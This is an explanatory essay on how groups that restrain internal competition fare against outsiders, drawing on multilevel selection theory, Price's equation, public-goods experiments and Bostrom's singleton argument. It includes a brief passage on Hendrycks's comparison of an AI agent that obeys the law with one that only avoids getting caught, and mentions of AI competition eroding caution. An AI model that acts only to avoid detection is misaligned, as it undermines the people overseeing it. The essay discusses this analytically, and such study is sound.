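# Competition between coordinated blocs and uncoordinated populations

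## What does it mean for a group to restrain competition among its members?

Many kinds of groups limit how hard their members compete with one another. Companies in a cartel agree not to undercut each other's prices, states in a league promise not to attack one another, fishing villages cap each boat's catch, and AI developers could agree to slow down together. Such a group usually faces outsiders who compete without the limit, and biologists, political scientists and philosophers have used ideas from evolution to ask how the group will fare alongside them.

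The biologist Steven Frank and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to give opposite answers on whether restraint helps a group compete. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, considers individuals who live close together, and so compete with their neighbours while depending on the same group. He argues that if neighbours could not compete, each could do better only by making the whole group more productive. Groups that curb internal rivalry should then do well against groups that do not. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers a power that gives up some productivity for things it values, such as art, play or conversation. Rivals that care only about growth outperform it, and in the long run it becomes marginal, dies out or drops the policy.

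Neither argument refutes the other. Both assume that the more productive group spreads, but Frank discusses limits that raise a group's output, while Bostrom discusses limits that lower it. People call both kinds "coordination", so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### Blocs, outsiders and selection

In a town with eight bakeries, six of the bakers agree to close on Sundays so that each of them gets a day off. The six are a *bloc*, a set of actors who have agreed, or are compelled, to limit competition among themselves. They would also be a bloc if a by-law forced them to close. The two bakers who open on Sundays are *outsiders*. They want the same customers as the six, but the agreement does not bind them. If one of the six sells bread from the back door on Sunday morning, that baker is a *free rider*, who benefits from the others' restraint without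 practising it. If nobody had agreed to anything, the eight would be an *uncoordinated population*, actors in the same environment who accept no common limit.

*Selection* is the process by which variants that survive, grow or attract more imitators become more common. It needs variation, retention and unequal success. The bakeries vary in their opening hours. These hours are retained because a shop mostly keeps the same hours from year to year, and an owner who starts a second shop uses them there too. If Sunday trade is good, success is unequal because the shops that open on Sundays earn more and expand. After some years, those shops produce a larger share of the town's bread, even if every baker would rather have Sunday off.

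These conditions do not require genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI systems and to the companies and governments that choose among them. The political scientists Lewis and Steinmo (2012), in *How Institutions Evolve*, apply them to institutions. They argue that institutions change because people constantly produce new variants on which selection and replication can work. Success in this sense does not imply merit. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proven fitter, but that would not make their victory good.

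Selection can also act at more than one level, which biologists call multilevel selection. For example, bakeries compete within a town, and towns compete with other towns for residents and trade. A habit that puts members at a disadvantage within their group may still spread if groups that have it do better than groups that lack it.

### Productive and costly restraint

A *productive restraint* is a limit that raises the group's total output. Bans on theft and free riding are the standard examples. A *costly restraint* lowers the group's output or power for the sake of something the group values, such as safety, leisure or peace.

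Frank's clearest example of productive restraint is inside the cell. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome of a pair normally has an equal chance of getting in. Neither chromosome has an advantage over its partner, so each can leave more copies only if the animal has more offspring. The interests of the parts align so closely that people tend to think of the genome as a single thing and forget that its genes might have competed.

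But curbing rivalry does not guarantee a gain. In some social insects, workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. In Frank's analysis this shifts reproduction from the workers to the queen, and need not by itself make the colony any more efficient. What makes a restraint productive is its effect on the group's total, and that total has to cover enforcement too. Whoever polices the others pays for it, and in Frank's models of disruptive competition policing spreads only when enough of the benefit flows back to those who police, or to their kin. (The strong and the rich end up doing most of it, because it costs them relatively less.)

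The same rule can be a productive restraint in one case and not in another. Suppose a fishing village has twenty boats working a bay. With no rule, they go out six days a week, the stock is thin, and each boat lands 30 tonnes a year. The village then limits every boat to three days a week. The stock recovers, and each boat lands 40 tonnes for half the work. Any one skipper could land more by going out all six days, so the village has to watch the harbour. The rule is a productive restraint because it raises the total catch from 600 tonnes to 800. Frank makes the same point with the example of overgrazing, in which a herder who overgrazes gains relative to the neighbours while the pasture yields less for everybody.

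Suppose trawlers from another port start fishing in the bay. They take whatever the villagers leave, so the stock stays thin. A village boat that goes out six days lands 24 tonnes, and one that keeps to three days lands 14. Even if the villagers obey the same rule perfectly, it now reduces their total catch by 200 tonnes a year and saves almost no fish. If they keep the rule anyway, they must have a reason other than the catch.

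If the villagers can instead drive the trawlers off, the three-day rule benefits them again, minus the cost of the patrol boats. This is often hard at sea because the fleets move and the authorities are slow. In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, Berkes, Hughes and colleagues warn that exploitation can deplete marine stocks faster than regulators respond, and they call for institutions with broad authority and a global perspective.

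Some rules leave a group worse off whether or not it has outside competitors. If the village also refuses to fish on holy days when the stock could bear it, it catches fewer fish. This makes it a little poorer, and if outsiders are competing with it, part of the catch it gives up goes to them. Bostrom worries about this kind of restraint, which is why he thinks that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could maintain it permanently.

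A rule that restrains every member of a bloc can leave each of them better off. A rule against robbery removes one of my options, but it also stops you from robbing me, and that protection may be worth far more to me than the option I lost. For a single actor, taken alone, a restraint seems only to remove options. Hendrycks compares an AI agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second will generally do better because it has more options. Members of a bloc face the same disadvantage when they deal with outsiders, who have kept all their options and have no obligations to the members.

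How long one waits also matters. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated people who learn a creative skill by copying the most skilled person they can find. In their model, generative AI makes the copies better on average but more alike, so fewer learners happen to surpass their teacher. Heavy users let the AI do most of the work, which in the main comparison halves both the average error and the spread of results. Light users only ask it for suggestions, which cuts the error by a fifth and the spread by a twentieth. When the two habits were simulated in separate populations, heavy use was ahead at first, but light use overtook it after 18 generations of learning.

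So light use looks like a disadvantage at first and productive later. Whether anyone reaches the productive stage depends on how the population is divided. When everyone mixes freely, heavy use drives out both light use and no use, since each person does better by switching to it. Light use can win when group boundaries are strong, because the more inventive groups then compete as groups. Nobody in this model agrees to a limit, so the light users are not quite a bloc, and the size of each effect is an assumption chosen to illustrate the contrast. Still, the model is a compact example of the puzzle because one set of assumptions produces both outcomes.

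### Four fates of a restrained group

Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI will "simply be outcompeted". "Outcompeted" could mean several things, some worse than others.

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". He considers "eudaemonic" agents, roughly beings that are conscious and do some things for their own sake, whose rivals do only what makes them spread. In the first sense, the rivals gradually obtain the resources the eudaemonic agents held, until those agents have nothing left and die out. This is what usually happens when one type of organism displaces another. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

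Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals use up space and matter that could have gone to something worthwhile. Whether it is a disaster for the group depends on what the group wanted. Villagers who care only about life in their own bay lose nothing they had if the rest of the coast grows rich. But for a bloc that wants to change what happens everywhere, such as one that wants nobody to build a dangerous machine, a shrinking share is close to defeat. The second outcome also may not last. Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents could forever stop much stronger neighbours from taking their property, though strict enforcement of property rights might confine the loss to resources that nobody yet owned.

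A group can also survive but give up its restraint, even without losing a contest. For example, the villagers might see what the trawlers earn, scrap the three-day rule and buy trawlers. Bostrom writes that restrained powers may be "forced to rescind" their policies, and that a power that expects to fall behind can cut back on what it values before any rival has overrun it. Imitation also depends on which group appears to be doing better. In Spruyt's *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994), a study of why some forms of political organisation displaced others, actors copied the type they *perceived* to be superior. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, a group of light users that looked at heavy users in an early generation would have seen them doing better, and might have switched just before its own light use became an advantage.

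Members may also leave. Alongside copying, Spruyt describes people who "voted with their feet". The skippers who most resent the three-day rule are likely to be the ones who could catch the most without it, and if they move to the next port, they take their boats and skill with them. Those who stay have fewer people for the patrols and more competition outside the bay. Losing members this way is worse for the bloc than losing the same number to death, because each member who leaves may become an outside competitor.

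These fates affect a group's members and its rule differently. When a group dies out, its restraint ends too, while a group with a shrinking share still has both its members and its rule. Imitation leaves the members but removes the rule, and an exodus may leave the rule formally in place with hardly anyone under it. Someone who judged restraint by counting surviving groups would miss these last two outcomes almost entirely.

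### What any case has to settle

Judging whether a bloc won or lost because of its restraint requires knowing what it restrained, what it gave up by doing so, who stayed outside, and how fast selection was acting.

A bloc usually restrains less competition than its name suggests. Bakers who all close on Sundays can still compete on price from Monday to Saturday, and may compete harder because those are the only days they can win customers. If the bakers do well, the closing rule may have helped, or weekday competition may have kept their shops good. The success of a group that restrains one kind of competition, but whose members compete fiercely in every other way, is therefore weak evidence of how a group that restrains most kinds would do.

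A group's loss from restraint has to be calculated by subtracting what members gain from one another's restraint and adding the resources they spend on policing. It also has to be measured by its effect on the group's ability to withstand the threats it faces. If a village's only threat is a raid, a rule that makes it poorer matters less if its defences are unaffected, while a rule that leaves it unarmed might matter a great deal even if it stays rich.

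The number of outsiders matters less than what they can reach. Trawlers that cannot enter the bay do not threaten its stock, however many there are. They can still undo part of the rule's effect if the village's former buyers turn to them and they fish other waters harder as a result. This movement of a restricted activity from the bloc to outsiders is called *leakage*.

Speed is the easiest of these to misjudge because, as Hendrycks points out, it should be measured in generations rather than years. Biological selection often needs hundreds or thousands of years to change a population conspicuously, whereas many generations of AI systems could pass within minutes. Bostrom similarly remarks that the "long run" may be quite short for minds that run as software and can copy themselves. For groups, the nearest thing to a generation is an occasion on which some of them fail, expand or copy a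 neighbour. Bakeries may face one every year, and villages perhaps once in a lifetime. A restraint that puts a group at a disadvantage may have lasted three centuries but gone through very few such occasions, in which case its age is weak evidence that it can survive competition.

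## Why does multilevel selection predict that cooperative groups win?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined two tribes competing for the same country. If one had more members who were loyal, brave and ready to help each other, it would usually win, and Darwin counted its victory as natural selection. But he also saw that the bravest members would die in the greatest numbers and leave the fewest children, so bravery should become rarer inside the tribe even while it helped the tribe win its wars.

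Biologists did not argue this out until the 1960s. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals breed less than they could, so that their group does not exhaust its food. This would be something like the fishing village's three-day rule, but with nobody enforcing it. Critics such as George Williams and John Maynard Smith replied that an animal that bred freely in such a group would leave more offspring than its neighbours, and its descendants would fill the group long before the group starved. One migrant could then bring free breeding into a group that still held back. Meanwhile, William Hamilton had found another explanation for much of the self-sacrifice in nature. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry the same gene. For a generation afterwards, most biologists treated appeals to "the good of the group" as a beginner's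 mistake.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried to rehabilitate group selection in *Unto Others* (1998), and Edward O. Wilson, the founder of sociobiology, later took their side. They accepted that selfish individuals do better than altruists inside any mixed group. But they claimed that altruists can still become more common overall, and simple arithmetic shows how.

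### Losing ground in each group, gaining overall

Sober and Wilson's example has two groups of 100. One contains 20 altruists and the other 80. Everybody would have ten offspring if nobody helped anybody. An altruist gives up one offspring and thereby adds five to the rest of the group, spread evenly over the other 99 members. (A skipper who keeps to the three-day rule is in much the same position, since the other boats land most of the fish that the skipper leaves.) The philosopher of biology Peter Gildenhuys reprints the results in order to dispute what they mean:

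| | Group with 20 altruists | Group with 80 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% |

In each group, each altruist has about one offspring fewer than each non-altruist, so the altruists' share of the group falls. Yet altruists make up 51.6% of all 2,400 offspring, up from 50% of the parents, because the group with most of the altruists grows more.

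The population geneticist George Price found a general way to separate these two effects. For each group, let p be the proportion of altruists, Δp the change in that proportion over a generation, and W the average number of offspring per member. Let P and W̄ be the proportion of altruists and the average number of offspring in the whole population. If the groups start out equal in size, then

W̄ × ΔP = Cov(W, p) + E(W × Δp)

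The covariance, Cov(W, p), measures how strongly groups with more altruists tend to have more offspring. The expectation, E(W × Δp), is the average change in the altruists' share within groups, weighted by each group's number of offspring. Their sum is the change in the altruists' share of the whole population, multiplied by the average number of offspring.

In the example, W is 10.8 in one group and 13.2 in the other, and W̄ is 12. The covariance is 0.36 and the expectation is −0.168. Their sum is 0.192, and dividing by 12 gives a rise of 0.016 in the altruists' share. Altruists gained 3.0 percentage points because their groups were productive, and lost 1.4 because their neighbours took advantage of them.

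The result depends heavily on how unevenly altruists are spread between the groups. If the two groups start with 30% and 70% altruists and the fitness effects stay the same, altruists fall from 50% of the population to 49.5%. If an act of altruism lowers the altruist's fitness by c and raises the fitness of others by a total of b, then in large groups altruists' share of the population grows when differences between groups account for more than c/b of the total variation in altruism. Here c/b is 20%. The 20–80 split puts 36% of the variation between the groups, and the 30–70 split only 16%.

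Biologists have long disagreed about whether to call this process group selection or kin selection. Under Hamilton's rule for kin selection, helping spreads when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and helped. This is the same as the rule above if r stands for the share of variation that lies between groups. Defenders of kin selection conclude that group selection adds only confusion. The dispute has been heated, and in 2011 more than a hundred biologists signed a letter to *Nature* criticizing a paper that Edward O. Wilson had co-written.

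Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, makes a version of this complaint against Sober and Wilson. Their table gives the fitness of altruists and non-altruists in groups of different composition, but not the fitness of the groups themselves. The groups also don't produce new groups, since their members disperse and mix before the next round. On this reading, the altruists did well because most of the help they gave went to other altruists. The averages over both groups support this, with 12.4 offspring per altruist and 11.6 per non-altruist.

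Gildenhuys is right that the table has no line for group fitness, but one is easy to add (10.8 and 13.2), and Price's equation uses it. Both methods give 51.6%. The dispute is over whether the group is a cause or just a convenient way of adding up. That matters to philosophers of biology but makes little practical difference to a fishing village. On either account, restraint spreads only if those who practise it deal mostly with others who do.

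### Why the gain fades

Suppose the two groups never mix and both keep growing by the same rule. The altruists' share of the total population keeps rising at first, reaching about 59% after eight generations. By then the mostly altruistic group makes up more than four fifths of the population, so outgrowing the other group can add little more to that share. Within the mostly altruistic group, the proportion of altruists has fallen in every generation. After about seventeen generations, altruists are back to half of the total population, and their share keeps falling towards zero.

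Sober and Wilson avoid this by having the groups dissolve into a common pool and form again, which gives altruists another chance to be grouped with each other. But if half the population is altruist, random groups of 100 will typically be within about five percentage points of an even split. For mixing alone to be enough with these costs and benefits, they would have to be about 23 points away from it. Something such as kinship or the freedom to choose one's companions has to sort altruists together.

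The alternative is to reduce the loss within groups. If selfish members gain nothing by being selfish, the within-group part of Price's equation shrinks to zero, and even slight differences between groups can decide the outcome. Blocs work this way. A cartel, for example, can fine members for undercutting, so it does not need to recruit unusually generous firms.

### Many small groups or a few large ones

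How strongly groups must compete for cooperation to win depends on how many groups there are. Traulsen and Nowak (2006) worked this out in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* for a simple population of m groups, each with at most n members. Individuals who do well in interactions within their group reproduce faster, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches its maximum size, it sometimes splits in two, and another randomly chosen group disappears.

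A single cooperator in this world has to overcome two obstacles. It must take over its own group, where it does worse than the defectors, and then its group must replace the m − 1 others. If payoffs affect reproduction only slightly and groups split rarely, the cooperator has a better chance of taking over the population than a variant that makes no difference would have when

(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b

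The left side grows with the number of rival groups that a cooperative group can outgrow. The right side is the handicap inside the group, and it grows with the number of neighbours the cooperator must displace. Rearranged, the condition is

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2)

or about 1 + n/m when there are many groups. The same thousand individuals can therefore be an easy or a hopeless case, depending on how they are divided:

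| Division of 1,000 individuals | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 100 groups of 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 groups of 50 | 3.8 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 13.5 |
| 5 groups of 200 | 67.7 |
| 2 groups of 500 | no factor is enough |

For 200 countries of ten million people each, the factor would be about 50,000. Large countries do contain a great deal of cooperation, so if the model is right, this process alone cannot explain it.

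The condition is also too favourable to cooperation in one respect. *Unto Others* and most later work don't specify which groups compete with each other, and *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models, including Traulsen and Nowak's, assume that every group competes equally with every other. Real groups mostly compete with their neighbours. If a cooperative group expands by founding a daughter group nearby, its next rival may well be that daughter, which is just as cooperative. Neither group then has an advantage over the other, so part of the benefit of cooperating cancels out.

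### Suppressing rivalry inside the group

Frank approaches the problem from inside the group. In his model each member has two traits: z, the effort it puts into grabbing a larger share of what the group has, and a, the effort it puts into policing the others. A bar over a letter marks the group's average. The member's success is

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The first factor is the vigour a member has left after policing, which uses up c per unit, and competing, which uses up d. The second is the member's share of the group's resources. A proportion ā is divided equally, and members compete for the rest, each getting more the more it competes relative to the average. The third is the group's overall success, which falls as unpoliced competition rises.

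If policing is complete, ā equals 1 and the middle factor is 1 for every member, however hard they compete. A member can then do better only by saving its own effort or living in a more successful group. In this sense, repressing competition aligns a member's interests with the group's.

Suppose a group of ten strangers has no policing, and competing does not in itself harm the competitor (d = 0). The average relatedness r is one tenth, because Frank counts each individual as part of its own group. A member who grabs more gets all of the extra share but suffers only a tenth of the damage. Competition therefore rises to z = 1 − r = 0.9, and the group achieves a tenth of what it could.

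When nobody yet polices, a little policing can spread if r < 1 − c. Among the ten strangers, it spreads at any cost below 0.9, but in a close family with an r of 0.8, it spreads only if the cost is below 0.2. Policing spreads less easily among relatives, though one might expect them to be keener on protecting the group, because they already hold back from competing with each other. Above that threshold, policing would cost them more than it saved. Strangers do so badly without policing that they benefit from it even at a high cost. This is encouraging for blocs, whose members are usually rivals.

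Half-hearted policing achieves little, however. Suppose that a rule fixes policing among the ten strangers at a = 0.5. They respond by competing harder, because half of what they put into it now goes to waste, and Frank's equation then puts the group's success at 18% of its potential, up from 10%. With a at 0.9 it is 53%, and at 0.99 it is 92%. If the cost c is 0.2, a member of the group with a at 0.9 ends up with a success of 0.43, against 0.10 with no policing at all. So policing pays for itself here several times over, but most of the gain comes from closing the last gaps. (Competition that is costly in itself changes this. Once policing has made it mostly useless, members may give it up.)

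Members who compete hard under strict policing endanger the group if the policing stops. Frank compares them to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure suits the depths but makes it burst at the surface. In the model, the level of competition that ten strangers reach under half-strength policing would completely ruin the group if the policing stopped. A bloc whose enforcement suddenly fails may therefore be worse off for a time than a population that never had any.

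In this model, those who police the group benefit at once because it becomes more productive, but punishers often get no immediate benefit. Someone who reports a cheat bears the cost alone while everybody enjoys the result, so people are tempted to cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Economists call this second-order free riding. Frank studies it with a model of ostracism, in which cooperators can pay to expel selfish members after an initial period, and those who remain then interact again. If d is now the cost of cooperating, K the weight of the later period and c the cost of punishing, punishment spreads from an initial level of zero when c < K(d − r)/(1 − d). If d is 0.3 and r is 0.1, c must be below 0.29 when the two periods count equally, and below 0.86 when the later one counts three times as much. So people have more reason to expel a cheat if they expect to stay together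 for a long time.

The biologist Richard Alexander, on whose work Frank draws, thought that human societies grew this way: those that limited competition among their own members did better in conflicts with other societies, and the limits spread. One of his examples is compulsory monogamy, which evens out the chances of marriage among young men, who are the most quarrelsome people in a society and also the ones it sends to war. This explanation is plausible but untested. It would account for why a society might be strict about marriage, even though marriage seems to have nothing to do with fighting.

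### When people can choose their rules

In Frank's model, members cannot leave their group. If they could, they might move to one without policing, and a group might lose all its members even though its rule is good for the group. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this with 84 people in Germany, in seven populations of twelve. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives a full account of the experiment.

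The experiment lasted thirty rounds. At the start of each round, every participant chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Each then received 20 money units and decided how many to put into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In a group of twelve, a unit in the pot was worth 1.6 to the group but 0.13 to the person who contributed it. Members of the sanctioning group then saw what the others had given and could reward or punish them. Punishing someone cost one unit and made that person lose three.

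In the first round, only 37% of people chose the sanctioning group. They gave more to the pot than people in the other group, an average of 12.7 units compared with 7.3, but they punished so heavily that they earned less, 38.1 units compared with 44.4. Free riders in the sanctioning group earned the least, 30.2 units.

From the fifth round, generous contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the group without sanctions, so people switched. By the last round, 93% had chosen the sanctioning group, and nearly all of them contributed everything they had. Contributions in the other group had collapsed. Members of the sanctioning group hardly needed to punish anyone by then, so punishers' earnings were less than 2% below those of second-order free riders, who contributed but left the punishing to others.

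The migrants' behaviour bears on the old objection that migration erases the differences between groups. An animal that joins a new group brings its genes with it, but a person can change habits on arrival. Of those who moved into the sanctioning group, 80% increased their contribution from one round to the next, and 27% went straight from giving nothing to giving everything. About 63% also began punishing immediately, although doing so was voluntary and cost them money. A human group can thus take in many outsiders and remain different from its neighbours, provided that the newcomers adopt its rules.

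People can also move or copy their neighbours far more quickly than groups die out. Estimates from New Guinea suggest that restraint may take centuries to spread if it does so only because whole societies disappear, whereas in the experiment it spread in a few rounds.

Later experiments in the same series showed that the sanctioning group owed its success to punishment. When Gürerk offered a group with punishment but no rewards, it did just as well. A group with rewards but no punishment started well and then deteriorated, because members mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating. In another version, participants read about the results of an earlier session before they began. They were less reluctant to join the punishing group and reached full cooperation sooner and with less punishment, so the early losses were partly due to participants not knowing what results to expect.

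The original experiment had only 84 participants in one laboratory. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it exactly with 1,008 people in seven European countries. They required that large majorities choose sanctions in the last round, and that those people contribute more and earn more than the others. Five laboratories met all the requirements. In Warsaw 83% chose sanctions but did not earn reliably more, and in Oxford only 64% chose them and the two groups earned almost the same. The replication did not find the initial aversion to sanctions, since more than half the participants in every laboratory chose them from the beginning. It did find the early losses, with the sanctioning group earning less in the opening round in every laboratory.

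The result is fairly solid, at least in Europe, but the design favoured the group with rules. The experiment made the restraint of sharing productive by increasing the pot by 60%. People outside the group could not raid it or take its customers, and the screens showed everyone which group was earning more. The sanctioning group also had to get through a few bad rounds, which a bloc with hostile neighbours might not survive.

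### Repeated dealings and rival groups

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Super-additive cooperation* that repeated dealings between people, as in a village, and competition between groups often keep people honest when combined, but that neither is enough alone.

The simulated populations each had 40 groups of 24 members, who met in pairs. One member could pass any part of an endowment to the other, who received double that amount and could then pass something back, which was also doubled. Each individual had an opening offer and a rule for responding to the partner's last move. Two individuals who *escalate*, giving back a bit more than they got, soon reach full cooperation, while two who *de-escalate*, giving back a bit less, end with nothing.

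With 100 rounds between the same partners and no competition between groups, escalators usually spread at first, but were then undone by a third type, which Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity. This type gives somewhat more than a stingy partner and somewhat less than a generous one. Someone offered 2 out of 10 might return 4, and someone offered 9 might return 6. When everyone already gives nearly everything, it hardly matters how strongly each individual escalates, so the strength of escalation drifts at random until ambiguous types can invade. De-escalators then replace the ambiguous types, and cooperation collapses. Making the relationships ten times longer did not help. Earlier models did not show this collapse because they left out such in-between responses.

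Without repeated dealings, competition between groups led to cooperation only under narrow conditions. At most a third of each group could migrate per generation, the richer group had to be very likely to win a contest, and people had to migrate before they cooperated. If they migrated afterwards, they took their gains with them, and a productive group could enrich its rival just before the two fought. In the fishing village, the skippers would make good money from the recovered stock and then spend it on boats in the next port.

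When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated dealings with competition between groups, cooperation within groups became common under a much wider range of assumptions. In some cases it survived even when two thirds of each group migrated every generation and groups competed with their own offshoots. Only about 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups, which would be far too little by the arithmetic of Sober and Wilson's example. It was enough here because repeated dealings had already made cooperation nearly self-sustaining within groups. Competition between groups only had to stop cooperation from decaying, which takes much less force than building it up against constant losses.

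However, individuals evolved to escalate only with members of their own group and to de-escalate with outsiders. To test this in people, Efferson and colleagues ran the exchange once per pair among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea who lived about 30 km apart and remembered no hostilities with each other. Each player received five kina, about half a good day's wage. For the 73 people who moved first, the odds of a larger transfer were about six times as high when their partner was from their own group. The 70 who moved second wrote down a response to every possible offer, and they escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other, as the combined model predicts.

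The match is striking, but it cannot show that the ancestors of the Ngenika and Perepka went through the history in the model. People who learned in childhood to trust their own group and be careful with strangers would play the same way. The argument rests mostly on the simulations, which are persuasive mainly because Efferson and colleagues tried 936 combinations of assumptions rather than picking one that worked. Field evidence on trust among workers in competitive industries also supports their conclusion. If they are right, a bloc's internal cooperation depends partly on having rivals, so a bloc that hopes to have none could lose some of that cooperation if it succeeds.

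### Who gains when the group wins

Alexander's example of monogamy suggests that rivalry between groups makes them fairer internally, but some models of conflict imply the opposite.

In *The evolution of power and the divergence of cooperative norms*, groups differ in how they distribute influence among their members. As the groups come into closer contact and fight more often, selection increasingly favours those in which members with more resources have more influence. Ordinary members of these groups cooperate with each other and with outsiders, and produce the wealth used in conflicts. The leaders who decide how the group behaves towards its rivals do not share their cooperative norms. A democratic group is at a disadvantage in war because its collective decisions reflect the habits of its cooperative majority.

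Inequality does not always mean that the powerful exploit the rest. NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, describes another model in which groups with a steep hierarchy put more total effort into conflicts than egalitarian groups. High-ranking members do most of the fighting because they have so much to gain from beating their counterparts in other groups. They lose so much by fighting that they end up with a smaller net benefit than the low-ranking members, who contribute nothing.

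The conditions that decide whether cooperation evolves may also decide what kind of leader a group gets. *Leaders of war*, a simulation of groups in conflict over natural resources, found that small groups, low migration and frequent contact between groups favoured "exploitative" leaders, while the opposite conditions favoured "heroic" ones who contribute heavily themselves. Traulsen and Nowak's condition and the simulations of group competition also require small groups and low migration for cooperation to evolve. Leaders could therefore take the most from their groups in the same circumstances in which selection most reliably makes those groups cooperative.

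These are all models, and they differ on which members bear the burden of the group's success. In all of them, selection between groups favours the resources and effort that a group can bring to a contest, not equality for its own sake. A bloc might therefore hold most of its members to strict limits, exempt the most powerful one, and still defeat a rival whose rules apply to everybody.

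## Why might a group that puts its values before growth lose?

A group that gains from cooperating can use the surplus to grow further or spend it on things its members value for their own sake. Bostrom expects groups that choose the latter to lose eventually.

Bostrom imagines *uploads*, human minds that run as software made from detailed brain scans. An upload can copy itself, and it can hire specialized software modules to do its accounts, write its letters, and in time perhaps run its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose ground. The economy could end up full of complex, productive systems with nobody conscious in them. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because friendship and music no longer help anyone to spread.

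People today do not live like this, although evolution produced them too. Bostrom attributes this to human tastes not having caught up with modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly any men want to. Humans also reproduce slowly, so the economy has outgrown the population and left a surplus. Both the tastes and the slow reproduction could change. The Hutterites, a religious sect that rejects birth control, have averaged nine children per woman, and a population of uploads could double in days.

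### From individuals to powers

One remedy would be to stop ruthless competitors from appearing. Error-correcting codes could prevent mistakes when uploaded minds copy themselves, but they could not control how a mind changes as it learns and combines with others. Some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if doing so helped them spread. A society that wanted to keep such people out would have to get rid of some of its members and then ban experiment and change.

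Bostrom prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that live full lives, so that those minds spread best under its rules. He doubts that a free market would do this on its own, because even if a million people all want such minds to exist in the distant future, each can see that one contribution makes no difference and spends the money on something else.

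A single country could pass this tax. Bostrom's case that it would not work for long runs roughly as follows:

1. A local power can shape selection inside its own borders.
2. Unless its rules maximise its total productivity, it will produce less than it could.
3. Rival powers that do maximise productivity will then outperform it.
4. Selection, which the power had tamed among its citizens, therefore returns as selection among powers.
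5. A singleton has no rivals, so it alone can go on sacrificing productivity for what it values.

Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution isn't heading somewhere terrible. His singleton could be a world state, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that most people hold and enforce. He also warns that creating a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

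The step from producing less to losing is the weakest. Bostrom himself doubts that the more efficient side would always wipe out the other in a general war for resources, because the fighters could make alliances. Minds that could prove their loyalty, perhaps by letting others inspect their motives, might join a coalition permanently. Those who cared about more than growth could bargain for good terms before the war ended, and keep them if their coalition won. But a coalition that has beaten everybody and can hold its members to their promises is a kind of singleton, so this route also leads to his conclusion, but through war.

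A group that expects to fall behind may give up some of its values early, so changes that selection would take centuries to produce can happen within a few years. The loss then depends on forecasts, which may be wrong. For example, a fishing village may scrap its catch limit today because it expects trawlers in ten years, even though they may never come.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same pressure on companies and countries that develop AI. If caution slows growth, the reckless gain power by growing faster, and the more conscientious lower their standards to keep up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises the political scientist Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition limits what happens on a large scale, even when everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. It also describes an argument by MacInnes and colleagues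 that a seemingly beneficial technology can leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive.

### What one percentage point does

Bostrom gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the argument works over time. Two blocs start at the same size. One puts everything into growth and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends part of its output on what it values and grows by 2%.

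| Years | Size of slower bloc | Size of faster bloc | Slower bloc's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19.2 | 27% |
| 200 | 52 | 369 | 12% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 2.6 million | 0.8% |

After a century the slower bloc is seven times larger than it was. So far it has been outcompeted in only one of Bostrom's two senses, by losing share. But if both blocs spend the same proportion of their output on weapons, the faster one outspends the slower by 2.7 to 1 after 100 years and by 131 to 1 after 500.

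The example makes the strong assumption that nothing disturbs the difference in growth for centuries. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that many modern practices seem to put countries at a disadvantage. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they could have more energy without the harms of pollution. Assadi suggests that such practices survive partly because technology changes so quickly that an institution suited to one level of technology has no time to displace the others before the next level arrives. Most countries also live far above subsistence and can tolerate some waste. If growth and invention ever reach limits, selection would have time to act on whatever practices remained, and people might have no surplus to protect them from it. On this view, the survival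 of generous or eccentric countries since the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence that they could survive indefinitely.

### How unity can pay for values

The groups that won in models of multilevel selection did so because cooperation made them more productive. A bloc can spend some of that gain and still compete. Suppose that unity raises its output by a fraction k above that of a disunited rival, and that it uses up a fraction v of its output on things that do not help it compete. It keeps pace if

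(1 + k)(1 − v) ≥ 1

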